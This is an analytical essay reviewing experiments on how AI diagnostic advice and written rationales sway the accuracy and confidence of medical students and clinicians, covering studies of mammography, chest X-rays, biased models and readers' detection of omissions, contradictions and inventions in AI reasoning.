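Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 students in their clinical years at the medical school attached to Zhongnan Hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 prescribing cases, each with five options, one of them correct. The advice came from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best. The model answered 73.4% of the full bank of 817 test cases correctly, while the students had scored 61.7% on a separate set of questions.

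The students drew cards that assigned them to one of four groups. Two groups saw a single recommendation, such as "B", and the other two saw probabilities, such as 70% for B and 30% for A. Within each pair, only one group also received a short explanation. Both groups in a pair got the same advice, so comparing them isolates the effect of the explanation.

For each case, the students first divided 100% among the five options. They then predicted how much more certain the advice would make them, saw the advice, and divided the 100% again. They earned more the closer their numbers were to the truth, under a formula that pays the most, on average, when people report what they believe. Good answers also raised money for patients with ALS.

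"Accuracy" in this experiment means the probability a student gave to the right option, so a student who put 60% on it scored 60%. The results therefore measure beliefs rather than prescriptions.

| Form of advice | AI right, no rationale | AI right, rationale | AI wrong, no rationale | AI wrong, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
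| Both combined | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Rationales raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.7) and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong (1.8 to 8.0). The persuasion view predicts this pattern. If the students had mainly used the rationales to find errors, their accuracy would have gone up when the AI was wrong.

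The effect was larger when the student and the AI disagreed at first. When the student was initially wrong and the AI was right, a rationale raised final accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. When the student was initially right and the AI was wrong, it lowered final accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3%. The gain and the loss were both about 14 points, as one would expect if the rationales were equally persuasive in both cases. RAIR and RSR cover the same two kinds of disagreement, but they count changed answers, whereas Khanna and colleagues measured changed probabilities.

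Rationales also made the students more certain. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by summing the squares of the probabilities each student gave the five options, which gives 0.2 for a student who thinks all five are equally likely and 1 for a student who is sure of one. With rationales, the average rose from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong, even though the students became less accurate when it was wrong.

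The evidence on wrong advice includes 1,028 responses but appears to rest on only four misleading rationales, as many as in the radiology trial. The responses work out at exactly four per student, and the students apparently all saw the same 15 cases. The confidence intervals account for differences between students, but not for the chance that these four rationales were unusually convincing or weak.

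The participants were also students, although the paper often calls them physicians. Khanna and colleagues think busy doctors would be more susceptible, but they could also be less so. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which convincing rationales for wrong answers misled laypeople but not physicians.

### Probabilities with a rationale

Khanna and colleagues found that the harm from a rationale was larger when the AI gave probabilities (6.6 points) than when it gave a single recommendation (3.1 points). They had expected probabilities to protect the students, since someone who sees that the AI gives its answer only a 70% chance can tell that it may be wrong. They suggest that students treat probabilities alone as a weak signal, and that adding a rationale makes the leading option convincing and removes the doubt.

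This is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. The two harms differ by 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 points (calculated from the standard errors in the paper), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities also did better on the wrong-advice cases than students who saw a single recommendation, even when both groups had rationales (11.6% compared with 7.3%). They had more accuracy to lose because the probabilities had already helped them.

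Part of that help may come from extra information rather than from caution. Khanna and colleagues treat the two formats as carrying the same information, but a student who sees "70% B, 30% A" also learns the AI's second choice. When A is the right answer, the probabilities show it as the alternative, while a rationale that argues for B could draw attention away from it.

An AI's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right may work better in place of a rationale than beside one. Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues tested something close to this in 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people in their experiments caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only the estimate. The first version of the paper had "The Persuasion Paradox" in its title, but in August 2026 the researchers changed the title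 and reported that the differences in error-catching among their four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = .055). The gap is large enough to justify a bigger experiment, but it is weak evidence so far.

### How a rationale could shift belief

Khanna and colleagues model persuasion with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. Their experiment had five options, but two are enough to show the idea. Let p be the probability that a student gives the AI's answer before seeing the advice, and let μ be the accuracy that the student attributes to the AI. After the advice, the probability should be:

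pμ ÷ [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)]

Suppose a student gives the AI's answer a 30% chance of being right and treats the AI as 73% accurate, which is close to its actual accuracy. Belief in the AI's answer then rises to (0.30 × 0.73) ÷ (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27), or 54%. If the student treats the AI as 88.2% accurate, belief rises to 76%. With five options instead of two, these figures become 82% and 93%, because a mistaken AI could choose any of four wrong answers and would be less likely to give this one.

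To represent a rationale, the model multiplies pμ by a persuasiveness weight, exp(λq):

pμ × exp(λq) ÷ [pμ × exp(λq) + (1 − p)(1 − μ)]

In this formula, q is how good the rationale seems to the reader, from 0 to 1, and λ is how susceptible the reader is to rationales that seem good. If either is zero, the weight is 1 and the rationale has no effect. A weight of about 2.8 would take the student in the example from 54% to 76%. The formula doesn't include whether the AI is right, so for a given q the weight increases belief in a wrong answer just as it does in a right one.

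The model also requires q to be the same on average for right and wrong answers. Khanna and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that the AI writes its rationale from what it has concluded, without knowing whether that conclusion is right. However, the rationale also has to fit the facts of the case. A wrong answer usually fits them less well, so its rationale may have to omit or distort a finding, and some readers may notice. Khanna and colleagues did not measure how convincing the rationales for right and wrong answers were.

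The experiment did not vary fluency either. A student who reads that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy may change their mind because of that fact, however well the sentence is written. The results are good evidence that rationales can persuade people of wrong answers, but they can't show that fluent prose was the reason.

### How much overreliance there was without a rationale

The 88.2% in the example comes from the experiment. Khanna and colleagues used their formula in reverse to infer how accurate each student thought the AI was from how far the student's beliefs moved. When the AI was right and gave a rationale, this inferred accuracy averaged 88.2%, which was 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy. In the abstract, they present those 15.2 points as the degree to which people overrate an AI that explains itself.

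Most of that excess appeared even when students saw no rationale. Those students responded to right advice as if the AI were 83.9% accurate, so the rationales accounted for only 4.3 of the 15.2 points. In the two-option example, a student who judged the AI's accuracy correctly would raise their belief from 30% to 54%. A typical student would raise it to 69% without a rationale and to 76% with one.

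When the advice was wrong, implied accuracy was 75.8% without a rationale and 79.2% with one. The total excess over 73% was smaller, and the rationales accounted for more than half of it. But the probability that students gave to the AI's wrong answer changed by 47.8 points on average without a rationale and 55.5 points with one, so the advice alone accounted for about 86% of the change. Even without a rationale, students who saw wrong advice ended up with only 14.3% on the right option.

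Calling all of the excess "overreliance" is also questionable. A student can remember something they know because of a recommendation, or learn something new from a rationale, so a large change of mind may be reasonable even though the formula counts it as overreliance.

Khanna and colleagues also argue that rationales made the students worse at telling good advice from bad. Their main evidence is that rationales increased the size of belief changes by 0.084 units when the AI was wrong and by only 0.030 when it was right. But students had usually given the right option a fairly high probability already, so they had less room to move toward it. Implied accuracy adjusts for this starting point, and on that measure the gap between right and wrong advice was 8.1 points without rationales and 9.0 with them. The students told good advice from bad about as well with rationales as without them, but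 trusted all of it somewhat more, as the persuasion view predicts.

### When the gains outweigh the losses

A rationale that persuades in both directions is still useful if the AI is right often enough. With the AI right 73% of the time, the net effect on accuracy was 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or a gain of 3.3 points. The break-even point is the accuracy p at which the gain and the loss cancel:

p × 6.3 = (1 − p) × 4.9

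p = 4.9 ÷ (6.3 + 4.9) = 0.44

On these figures, rationales improve overall accuracy whenever the AI is right in more than about 44% of cases. Almost any system a hospital would consider buying should exceed that. If the two effects stayed the same for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the net gain would be 5.2 points. The experiment that best supports the persuasion view is therefore also a reason to show rationales in general, if a hospital cares only about average accuracy.

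An AI that passes the test on average may still fail it on rare diseases. At 73% accuracy, the net benefit disappears if the errors that rationales cause are about 3.5 times as harmful as the errors they prevent. Clinicians might also be worse at catching the most harmful errors.

The 44% is uncertain. If the true gain were at the bottom of its confidence interval and the true loss at the top, the break-even point would be 62%. With the gain at the top and the loss at the bottom, it would be 19%. *AI Transparency Paradox*, with the same 257 students and 3,855 decisions, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which puts the break-even point at 52%. It also reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but those two effects imply only about 1.9. The two versions also differ on who was affected. The later paper reports the 14-point gain and loss for students whose first answers were wrong or right,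 while the earlier one reports almost identical numbers for students who were uncertain at first. Such changes are common in drafts, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

### Who gained, who lost, and selective rationales

Khanna and colleagues also divided the students by how often their first choices were right and by how certain they were. They call the groups "experts" and "novices", though all were students. The break-even points below follow from the effects in the paper.

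| Group | First choices | Initial certainty | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Calibrated experts" | More often right | High | +5.0 | −5.9 | 54% |
| "Humble experts" | More often right | Low | +3.6 | −12.4 | 78% |
| "Overconfident novices" | Less often right | High | +14.9 | −3.7 | 20% |
| "Uncertain novices" | Less often right | Low | +4.8 | −3.0 | 38% |

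The "humble experts" were students who often had the right answer but were unsure of it. When the AI was wrong, a rationale cut their accuracy from 22.4% to 10.0%. An AI would have to be right about 78% of the time before rationales helped them on balance. With this AI, rationales lowered their accuracy by 0.7 points overall, but raised that of the "overconfident novices" by 9.9 points. It makes sense that bad advice does more harm to people who have more right answers to abandon, and that doubt makes them more likely to abandon one.

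The analysis was exploratory, however, and the groups were small. A test of whether the more competent students lost more from rationales when the AI was wrong fell short of statistical significance. Elsewhere in the paper, Khanna and colleagues report a net gain of 1.0 point for the "humble experts" instead of a loss.

Based on these results, they argue for showing rationales selectively. They estimate a gain of 4.4 points from showing a rationale only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, and 4.7 points from showing rationales only to less competent users, compared with 3.3 points from showing them in every case. They criticize the European Union's AI Act, which they read as a universal mandate to explain, although the Act does not require a rationale with every answer.

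The comparison is flawed because the larger gains apply only where each rule shows a rationale. The confidence rule shows one in 52% of cases, and the competence rule shows them to half the students. Averaged over all cases, the gains are about 2.3 and 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 from showing rationales to everyone. The confidence rule had little chance of doing better because the AI's confidence was a very poor guide to its errors. The AI was right in 74.4% of the cases that passed the threshold, hardly more than its overall rate.

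If a system showed rationales only when its answer was right, the average gain would be 0.73 × 6.3, or 4.6 points, only 1.3 points more than the gain from always showing them. A system that could detect its own errors that reliably would do far more good by withholding the wrong answers.

Khanna and colleagues estimate that selective rationales are worth up to $2.59 billion a year, compared with $1.82 billion for universal ones. They assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. On those assumptions, a 3.3-point improvement would be worth about $182 billion, so the published amounts are too small by a factor of 100. Even the corrected amounts would not be credible, because Khanna and colleagues also assume that changes in students' stated probabilities translate directly into errors avoided in hospitals around the world.

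Based on the numbers in the table, withholding rationales only from people like the "humble experts" would help them slightly, by less than one point. But a hospital would need to know which of its clinicians were both competent and unsure, probably case by case.

### A trial with deliberately misleading explanations

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a much larger harm and almost no benefit. They randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Teng and colleagues conclude that for such students the danger from AI falsehoods outweighs the benefit of correct guidance.

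The students in *Study* (Solan, 2026) had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main clinical rotations. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy was 21% without an explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Average confidence on a three-point scale was 1.42 without an explanation, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students who saw misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

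The misleading explanations steered students toward the specific wrong option they promoted. That option made up 70% of the wrong answers in the group that saw these explanations, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. Given the accuracy figures, students chose the promoted wrong option about 64% of the time with the misleading explanation and about 20% of the time without it.

The weak effect of correct explanations is harder to reconcile with the persuasion view. If any fluent explanation could lead students to its conclusion 64% of the time, accuracy with correct explanations should have been near 64%, but it was 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less plainly to one option. The researchers also designed the misleading ones to be plausible, often by building a flawed conclusion on accurate premises, and may have made them more persuasive than the correct ones.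 The explanations varied in how persuasive they were, which a single average value of q would hide. On the most persuasive questions, 82% of students picked the promoted wrong answer, against 18% of those without explanations. On the less persuasive ones, the figures were 42% and 23%.

The students had very little knowledge to help them resist a wrong answer. Their 21% accuracy without help is about what guessing would produce on five-option questions. The comparison group also seems to have received no AI advice, so the trial measures the combined effect of a wrong answer and its explanation. A wrong answer without an explanation might have misled many of the same students.

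### Chest X-rays and true statements that mislead

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, tested people with more clinical training. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 X-rays, and an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, for each one. The AI gave no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a short written explanation for 20, a heat map of the image areas that had influenced it for 20, and both for the remaining 20. Its suggestions were right 70% of the time.

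The written explanations came from a model that Kayser and colleagues had trained on radiology reports. It first chose a finding and then generated text to go with it, much as in the persuasion view. Participants ranked written explanations highest on average, and they judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only a text explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Kayser and colleagues also asked three experienced radiologists to rate how much correct information each explanation contained. The text was most misleading when it was rated highly but supported a wrong finding. In those cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw its suggestion alone. The five steps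 for the panic attack are also dangerous because they contain correct information that supports a wrong answer.

Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because participants who saw a heat map alongside equally fluent text were misled less often than those who saw text alone. The map may have helped them check the text. If the text described a shadow at the base of the left lung but the map highlighted the right lung, they could see that something was wrong.

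The four conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy when results were averaged over right and wrong advice. Across all the wrong suggestions, Kayser and colleagues report significant differences only between text and the other kinds of explanation. Compared with the suggestion alone, they report significant harm from text only for wrong findings whose explanations were mostly correct.

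## The view that wrong advice misleads with or without a rationale

Among the Wuhan medical students, wrong advice by itself caused about 86% of the shift toward the AI's wrong answers, and rationales caused the rest. Some experiments with practising clinicians suggest a similar pattern. If a wrong answer alone is enough to mislead a doctor, rationales may be only a minor cause of overreliance, and a hospital that removed them would still have most of the problem.

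A wrong diagnosis from an AI can mislead a doctor even without a rationale. If the screen in the emergency department shows only "panic attack", the doctor still learns that a system that is usually right produced that diagnosis. It is reasonable to give this some weight, but the diagnosis may also appear before the doctor has finished thinking, so it can affect which questions the doctor asks and whether anyone looks at the woman's calf.

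If this view is right, clinicians who see a wrong answer without a rationale should do much worse than they would alone, and adding a rationale should make little further difference. A good deal of evidence supports the first prediction, but much less supports the second.

### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In the best-known demonstration, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Every mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

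The suggestions came without written reasons, but screenshots in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, show that the interface could also display a heat map.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
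| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated only two or three of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms, while very experienced ones correctly rated five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested rating that was too high. In a clinic, that error could send a healthy woman for tests she doesn't need.

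These numbers make the harm look larger than it was. The radiologists did all the readings with the simulated AI, so the fall from about 80% to 20% combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without help, right suggestions would have raised that figure by 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 40. Sánchez adds that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in systems hospitals use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

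A more recent experiment included the unaided readings that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), whose work Sánchez describes, had ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Eye tracking also showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had failed to flag them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

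The AI had marked nothing on these cancers, so it had given the readers no rationale. Their mistakes resemble the omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But the study is good evidence that people can rely too much on an AI that gives no reasons.

### Physicians who could see that the AI was wrong

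Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians followed a wrong classification even though they got feedback after every decision. Radiologists reading a mammogram, by contrast, don't immediately find out whether their rating was right.

Their two experiments involved 223 people, recruited through an online platform, who said they were practising doctors. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, participants saw only this label, decided whether to give the drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

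The patients' labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for patients with either label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity | Correct rating |
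|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The two groups of patients differed only in their labels, so the labels must have caused the gaps between them. In the first experiment, following the labels did harm. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of patients with the high label would recover, compared with 48% of those with the low label, because fewer low-label patients got a drug that worked.

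This also helps explain why the physicians didn't notice the mistake. A physician who treated patients at the average rates would see about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover and only 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. The label would seem to predict recovery well, although the physician's own treatment decisions caused the difference. To discover the error, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients in each group.

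In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, so about 21 patients recovered in each group. But a typical physician would have seen about 16 patients with the high label take the drug and recover, and only about eight with the low label. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people overestimate a treatment when they often see it followed by recovery. The physicians left about 25 patients each untreated on average, and most of those patients also recovered. Looking at them could have corrected the overestimate.

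It would be unfair to treat all of this as a failure to learn. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and the instructions didn't mention whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the classification may have been sensible given this uncertainty. Sixty patients are also fairly noisy evidence. If the program drew each recovery at random, the recovery rates among a physician's treated patients in the two groups could easily differ by 14 points by chance. Chance would favour each label equally often, so it can't explain why the average ratings differed by about 20 points. But a physician who initially trusted the AI could reasonably have kept some of that trust.

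The experiment also can't show that the AI caused the high overall ratings of a useless drug. Nobody in it treated patients without labels, and people often overrate ineffective treatments when most patients recover anyway. Only the difference between the two groups measures the effect of the labels.

In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable the AI had been and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. An earlier experiment by the same team found the same deference among members of the public, so medical training did not obviously protect the physicians in this task. Doctors may do better with real patients when they can draw on histories, test results and familiarity with the disease.

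### A biased model with and without heat maps

Neither experiment compared people who saw an explanation with people who did not. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states.

The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which means that the lungs can't keep up with the body's needs. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, and their accuracy was 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with an AI that had analysed the chest X-ray. The AI's predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of these patients and from a model that the researchers had deliberately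 biased for the other three.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model with such a bias, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The biased model's maps highlighted bones, among other areas, because low bone density is a sign of age. A clinician who understood the map could have seen that the prediction was not based on the lungs.

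| Change from unaided accuracy | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions caused most of the harm on their own. Heat maps reduced it by about 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.7-point increase in harm to a 7.2-point reduction. Even a 2.7-point increase would be less than a quarter of the harm caused by the biased predictions themselves. This supports the view that the answer affects clinicians much more than the explanation does.

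The same results can show how often an AI can be badly wrong before it stops being useful. Without heat maps, the loss from the biased model would cancel out the gain from the standard one if clinicians saw the biased model in about one case in five. With heat maps, the figure is about one in three. The second estimate looks better for explanations, but the differences between the two groups were small enough to be due to chance.

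The heat maps didn't reliably expose bad answers. They highlighted the wrong part of the body, yet clinicians still did much worse than they had done alone. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone, for example, has to work out that the model has mistaken old age for pneumonia.

Written rationales could affect clinicians differently from heat maps. A rationale that read "pneumonia is likely because the patient is 84" would make the mistake much easier to spot. But a language model could also write a plausible paragraph about the lungs that never mentioned age, and the clinician might find it more convincing than a heat map. Kayser and colleagues found that text misled people more than heat maps did. The small effect of the heat maps is therefore weak evidence about whether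 written rationales help or harm.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field, reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction, and 88.5% accurate when the AI also highlighted parts of the image. The prediction again accounted for most of the gain. But the same caution applies, because these figures combine right and wrong predictions.

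### Deference to advice from any source

Some of this deference may have little to do with AI. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians significantly less accurate under either label, even though radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI.

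*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) reports a similar result for specialist advice. In a randomised study, internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had written them, and they rated the two kinds of advice equally highly.

Doctors routinely act on the advice of colleagues who know more about a particular disease. A doctor who treats an AI as another consultant may do the same with its advice. AI training may not be enough to break this habit. In a trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with 20 hours of such training still reasoned worse when given a language model's errors.

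Experiments with source labels can't settle whether rationales matter, because they keep the advice the same and change only its supposed author. If physicians respond equally to both labels, they may be generally willing to take advice, or they may find its content convincing, including any reasons in it, regardless of who wrote it.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* varied the supposed source of the advice and whether the X-ray carried a visual annotation. Physicians were most accurate when they received annotated advice they believed came from an AI, and those who were not specialists in the task benefited considerably. The experiment shows that source and explanation can both matter, but because all the advice was correct, it does not show what happens when the advice is wrong.

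### The legal risk of overruling an AI

Doctors in hospitals also have a reason to defer to AI that participants in an experiment do not, because a patient may sue them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented to mock jurors. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain and the patient suffered irreversible damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

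When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the first case and 78.7% in the second. They did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Jurors were also less likely to rule against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate.

These results give doctors a reason to agree with the AI whatever its answer. If it flags a bleed, a doctor who dismisses the warning takes a legal risk. If it finds nothing, a doctor who agrees has some legal protection if both are wrong. The doctor treating the woman with the clot might therefore feel safer accepting "panic attack", though fear of missing a clot could just as well lead the doctor to order a scan.

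Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation as well as for rejecting a right one. An opinion article that Sánchez cites reports that the body handling negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The American Medical Association has asked for laws that would protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

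Bernstein and colleagues measured how jurors judge doctors, not how doctors behave. Doctors who know about such verdicts may plausibly defer more or order extra tests, but Sánchez classes the claim that AI leads to more defensive testing as an untested hypothesis. Fear of a lawsuit can't explain the deference in the experiments with radiologists, physicians and hospital clinicians, because nobody could sue them over a simulated case. If that fear matters at all, it would add to the deference those experiments found.

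The verdicts also don't show what effect a rationale would have. A doctor who rejects a bare label could later tell a jury that the AI gave no reasons. Rejecting five written steps might be harder to defend, especially if the steps were in the patient's record. But a doctor who noticed that the steps left out a symptom would have a good reason to give the jury.

### How much harm is left for a rationale to do

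Wrong advice without a rationale can cause most of the overreliance, and adding a rationale can still make it worse. In the Wuhan experiment, accuracy was about a third lower when the wrong advice came with a rationale than when it came alone.

Experiments in which wrong labels cause many errors also leave little room to detect further harm from a rationale. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly, so even a perfectly persuasive rationale could have lowered their accuracy by at most 19.8 points. The very experienced radiologists got 45.5% right, so their accuracy could have fallen by up to 45.5 points. A rationale may therefore matter most for clinicians who usually resist a wrong label, such as the dermatologists who mostly kept their correct answers.

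A hospital deciding whether to buy a system should worry mainly about wrong answers, since these can mislead its doctors with or without a rationale. Once the hospital has bought the system, its doctors will see those answers anyway, and the people who design the screen can choose only what to show beside them. They need to know how much harm or benefit a rationale adds, even if the wrong answers themselves cause most of the harm.

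## Whether readers can find the fault in a flawed rationale

How much a rationale adds to the harm of a wrong answer depends partly on whether readers can spot the fault in the rationale. People who expect rationales to protect clinicians assume that a wrong answer usually comes with a wrong step, and that finding that step takes less work than redoing the diagnosis. Others expect rationales to persuade clinicians, because they assume the steps will usually look sound. Both views may be right about some rationales, because some faults are much easier to see than others.

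### Three faults in one diagnosis

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. His notes record that the pain came on suddenly and spread to his back, and that his systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) is 168 in the right arm and 126 in the left. These findings point to an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. The AI diagnoses a heart attack and recommends a blood thinner, which could worsen bleeding from the tear. Its rationale could be faulty in at least three ways.

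| Fault | The rationale | How a doctor could find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Lists his age, his high blood pressure and the chest pain, but not the pain in his back or the difference between his arms | Know what else is in the notes and see that it matters |
| Contradiction | Describes the pain as sudden in one step and as building up slowly in another | Compare two steps on the screen |
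| Invention | Describes a heart tracing typical of a heart attack, when the tracing in the notes is normal | Compare one step with the notes |

A doctor can catch the contradiction by reading the screen, and the invented finding by checking the heart tracing. The omission is harder to catch because nothing on the screen marks it. Any short rationale leaves out nearly everything in the notes, so the doctor has to know which missing finding matters, and a doctor who knows that has nearly reached the right diagnosis already.

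The omission is also the most useful fault to find, because the missing detail, the difference between the man's arms, suggests what else could be wrong with him. Catching the contradiction or the invention only removes a reason to believe he has had a heart attack.

### An experiment with 800 readers

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often people notice these three kinds of fault in *Critical or Compliant?*. They recruited 800 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The situations came from a test set already labelled by annotators, and half of the verdicts contradicted the label.

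The researchers had GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, write the rationales and checked that the reasoning was sound. They left some rationales unchanged and put one fault into each of the others. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one. For an invention, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

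Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Rationale | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

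About 60% of people missed the omissions, compared with about a third who missed the contradictions or inventions. These rates slightly overstate how well people found the faults, because 15.5% also reported an error in text that had none. Omissions raised error reports by only 24 percentage points above that level, while contradictions and inventions raised them by more than 50.

Participants reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was wrong. They caught 48% of omissions with wrong verdicts and 31% with right ones, compared with 82% and 55% of contradictions and 78% and 51% of inventions. But they also reported errors in 27% of clean rationales when the verdict was wrong, compared with 4% when it was right. The gap between the rates for omissions and clean rationales was no wider with wrong verdicts (21 points) than with right ones (27 points). Participants seem to have treated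 a verdict they disagreed with as a sign of bad reasoning.

That inference is sensible but helps only readers who already suspect the answer is wrong. These readers usually did. When the reasoning was clean, their agreement averaged 5.86 with right verdicts and 2.54 with wrong ones. A doctor who can't yet tell a heart attack from a dissection would have no such suspicion.

People who missed a fault rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, about the same as people who saw text without a fault. Those who reported the fault gave much lower ratings, 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust. This doesn't prove that noticing a fault lowers trust, because people who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for faults.

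Park and colleagues also counted people who missed the fault and still gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust. This happened with 27.5% of omissions, 14.5% of contradictions and 13.0% of inventions. An appendix puts the figure for omissions at 42% with right verdicts and 35% with wrong ones. The 27.5% can't be an average of these because it is lower than both. Omissions have the highest rate in both sets of figures.

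### Why omissions matter most

Omissions, the fault that people were worst at finding, were also the most common fault in the AI rationales that Park and colleagues studied. They had six models reason about 200 situations and used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, to label the faults. They report omissions in roughly 56–68% of the rationales, depending on the model, and far fewer contradictions and inventions. Those percentages are doubtful, because a separate check found a fault of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's rationales. The larger figures may instead be the share of faults that were omissions, which would still make omissions the most common fault.

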